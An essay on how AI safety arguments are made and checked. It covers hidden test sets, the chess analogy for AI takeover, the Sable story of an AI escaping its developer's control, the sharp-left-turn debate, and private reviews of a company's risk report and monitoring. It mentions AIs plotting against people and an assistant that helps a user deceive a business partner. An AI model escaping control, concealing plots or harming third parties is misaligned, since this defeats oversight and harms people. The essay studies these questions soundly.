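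People who write safety arguments can also tailor them to the examples used to test them. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe and argues that the risk from them is low. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that handling eight listed dangers means little unless they are a "held out test set", dangers that nobody had explicitly thought about how to handle. Otherwise they don't represent what happens when something unexpected comes up. To avoid this, outsiders could write the list after the company has finished designing its safeguards.

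The best objection to secret tests is that nobody else can check them. A scenario might be ambiguous, or the scoring might penalize a good reply, and readers who saw only the score couldn't tell.

A test with hidden scenarios only has to be secret while it is in use. Testers can publish a few sample scenarios, have independent people score some of the replies, and release the full set when they retire the test. They will have to retire it eventually even if nobody leaks a question, because each time a developer adjusts the model in response to a score, the model becomes slightly better fitted to the hidden cases. The testers should therefore limit the number of attempts and report how many the developer made.

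### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. To explain why they can't say exactly how, they compare the situation to a chess game. Someone playing against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can safely predict losing without being able to predict its moves, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as Stockfish does.

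Chess ratings make that kind of prediction precise. If one player's Elo rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula doesn't include any moves, so it is a mistake to say that a prediction of success is worthless unless it comes with a route.

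But people can trust the formula because it rests on a huge number of finished games, with fixed rules and the same pieces on both sides. No such record exists for AIs trying to take over the world. An AI would also start at a disadvantage, since people own the computers and power stations, and in chess a large enough handicap lets the weaker player win. Defenders of the analogy can reply that the handicap might not hold, because the world offers far more possible moves than a chessboard, including some that no human knows about. That is a good reason not to feel safe, but it doesn't replace the missing record. Given the analogy, an author doesn't have to predict which route an AI would take, but still needs separate evidence about the AI's abilities and starting position to claim that it would win.

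Yudkowsky and Soares do describe one route to extinction. Part of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its developer's control and eventually destroys humanity. They can tell this story and consistently deny that it is a prediction, because even an unlikely route is a counterexample to the claim that none exists.

In her review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier (2025) complained that the book's argument depends on AI suddenly becoming vastly more capable, an assumption it does little to defend. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar complaint. Saying that the story isn't a prediction is a fair answer to doubts about the particular weapon Sable uses. It doesn't answer Collier, because a sudden jump is a large part of the reason for thinking that people would get no second chance, whichever route the AI took. An author who disowns the details of a story should say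 which parts are essential to the argument, so that critics know which to challenge.

### Arguments that get stuck on details

Suppose a critic publishes the diagnosis case, and the company responds with a rule that its assistant must not help anyone deceive a spouse. A month later, a man asks for help hiding debts from his business partner. The assistant helps because it still considers other people's interests only as far as the user would, and the critic may regret having published the example.

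Soares took the more general approach in a 2022 post about what he calls the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities begin to extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. He goes through a series of research plans and argues that most fail to address this problem. One plan is to train AIs to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares asks how the truthfulness would survive the turn. He thinks nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI directed at any chosen aim, even one as simple as making diamonds.

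Another plan is to train a second AI to report what the first one knows. Soares replies that the first AI's concepts might quickly become unreadable to the second. He imagines someone scanning mammals' brains throughout evolution and understanding them fairly well, until one species invents language and abstract mathematics.

If Soares is right, protecting one plan against one imagined failure achieves very little, because all the plans share the same fault. One objection is that a general fault should produce particular failures, and an author who can't describe any may be wrong about the fault. The critic of the assistant can describe several, adding the man with the debts and perhaps a teenager who wants to hide an injury from a coach. These cases have little in common except a neglected third person, so no rule about marriage will fix them all. The risk of distraction is therefore usually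 a reason to give several varied examples instead of one, and seldom a reason to give none.

### What vagueness can hide

Paul Christiano replied that Soares's argument had fatal holes "hidden by its vagueness", and that if the argument was really so important, people should work hard to make it more concrete and deal with the holes. He wanted examples of the difficulty, an account of where it would appear in a particular plan, and a willingness to revise the argument if that account turned out to be wrong. He didn't require the argument to be formal.

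Christiano thought existing plans failed for more basic reasons, which he could already describe in concrete stories. He knew of no plan that survived those problems and then failed because of a sharp left turn. He compared the argument to telling cryptographers not to bother with a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard, though he admitted the comparison was unfair.

Another commenter objected that researchers often notice a pattern in how plans fail before they can state it exactly, and compared ignoring the pattern until then to insisting that nobody has any idea whether an updated vaccine works before the final trial. This is a reasonable defense of hunches, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano, who was willing to generalize from a collection of concrete failures and complained that this argument wasn't based on any. A hunch can justify spending one's own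 time on a problem, but it is a much weaker reason for other people to abandon their plans, because they can't check it.

Yudkowsky himself has argued for being specific. His 2012 post *Be Specific* treats moving from an abstract statement to a particular instance as a skill people can practice. Liron Shapira wrote a series of posts on the same skill in 2019. In one of them, *The Power to Demolish Bad Arguments*, someone complains that a company exploits its workers, and Shapira asks for an example of a specific worker and what the company did to him. The speaker turns out to have had no definite claim in mind.

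Failing to think of an example on the spot is only weak evidence that a claim is false, since people are sometimes right about things they explain badly. Someone who complains about wages might have read good statistics but never met a worker. Asking for an example still helps clarify what a claim means, though, and an author who has spent years on a proposal has had plenty of time to think of one.

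Soares asks for specifics too. When an imagined critic calls him overconfident, he asks whether the critic has any specific ideas for solving the problem. He then suggests that they each list ways of training an AI, so that he can explain why each of the critic's ideas would fail, or find one that surprises him. Such an exchange could have given Christiano the examples he wanted, or shown that Soares had trouble producing them.

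### Private review

An author with a good reason not to publish examples can show them to someone privately. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes did this kind of private review for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

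Someone who had read only the public version would therefore have been overconfident in the monitoring, at least by METR's assessment. The review doesn't establish why Anthropic withheld those examples, and the company may have had good reasons. But readers should still allow for the fact that authors may withhold bad news more often than good news. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company withholds 60 percent of its unflattering examples and 30 percent of its flattering ones. If a fifth of all its examples are unflattering, a withheld example has a one in three chance of being unflattering, compared with one in five if the company withheld both kinds equally often.

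A private reviewer can also notice when a public statement is accurate but not very informative. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true overall figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

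The public still has to trust the reviewer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it lacks independence and staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. In the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed only minor points, and none of their conclusions, after hearing from the company. That is reassuring about the October review, but it doesn't prevent Anthropic from vetoing or redacting a later one.

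Cotra, who works on investigations like these at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but could form their own view of the difficult scientific questions. Other companies could try the same safety methods, and outside scientists, who gain less from faster AI development, could help set standards. People could also tell which evaluators were competent. Publishing the evidence would also address part of Gyges's complaint, because a reviewer who is too friendly with a company would find it harder to hide a weak investigation. Cotra concedes that there will always be some gaps, because companies have confidential information.

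Reviewers can at least tell readers how much depends on those gaps. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) tried to mark which conclusions rested on nonpublic evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also described every redaction that mattered. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

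These statements help most when little is missing. In the November assessment of research speed, most of the best evidence was missing, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. In a case like that, a company that can't publish its evidence could let two groups examine it separately and publish both conclusions.

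### Predictions, parallels and proofs

Authors can also commit to an example before revealing it. Suppose a researcher writes down what she expects an AI system to do, adds a long random string, and runs the text through a *hash function*, a standard procedure that turns any text into a short code. She publishes the code immediately and the text a year later. In practice nobody can recover the text from the code, and the random string keeps people from confirming a guess at the prediction. If she changed even a comma, the code would no longer match. Testers could use the same technique to prove that they didn't alter a secret scenario after seeing the results.

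A forecaster could cheat by committing to fifty predictions and revealing only the three that came true. To prevent this, she should announce how many codes she has published and reveal all the texts by a fixed date. Somebody else should also decide whether each prediction came true. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a company's risk threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The forecaster would face a similar temptation if she judged her own vague predictions.

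The chess argument doesn't rule out committing to testable predictions. Someone playing Stockfish can't foresee its moves, but she can still predict that her position will be clearly worse by move 30. Similarly, someone who expects a sharp left turn could state in advance what researchers should observe shortly before it, and what would count against the idea.

Another substitute is an example from a similar field. A security researcher can explain a dangerous type of software flaw by describing one that the developer has already fixed. Soares uses evolution this way when he points out that natural selection favored reproduction, yet humans invented birth control. Readers can understand the mechanism without learning how to build anything. But a parallel must share the features that matter. As one of Soares's imagined critics observes, natural selection never *tried* to make humans care about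 passing on their genes, whereas AI developers can try to give a system particular aims. The parallel shows that a process can produce a capable mind with unintended aims, but it is much weaker evidence that developers who are watching for the problem would fail to prevent it.

A formal argument may need no example at all. Let $A(r)$ be how strongly a user would approve of reply $r$ after reflection, and let $H(r)$ be the harm the reply does to other people. If an assistant ranks replies only by $A$, then whenever

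$$A(r_1) = A(r_2),$$

it ranks the two replies equally, even if $H(r_1)$ is far greater than $H(r_2)$. Nobody can answer this by arguing about marriage or illness. A defender could deny that the assistant ranks replies this way, or reply that the problem hardly matters because people who reflect seldom approve of harming others. The second reply is a claim about what people are like, and to test it someone would have to look at actual requests in which users wanted something at another person's expense.
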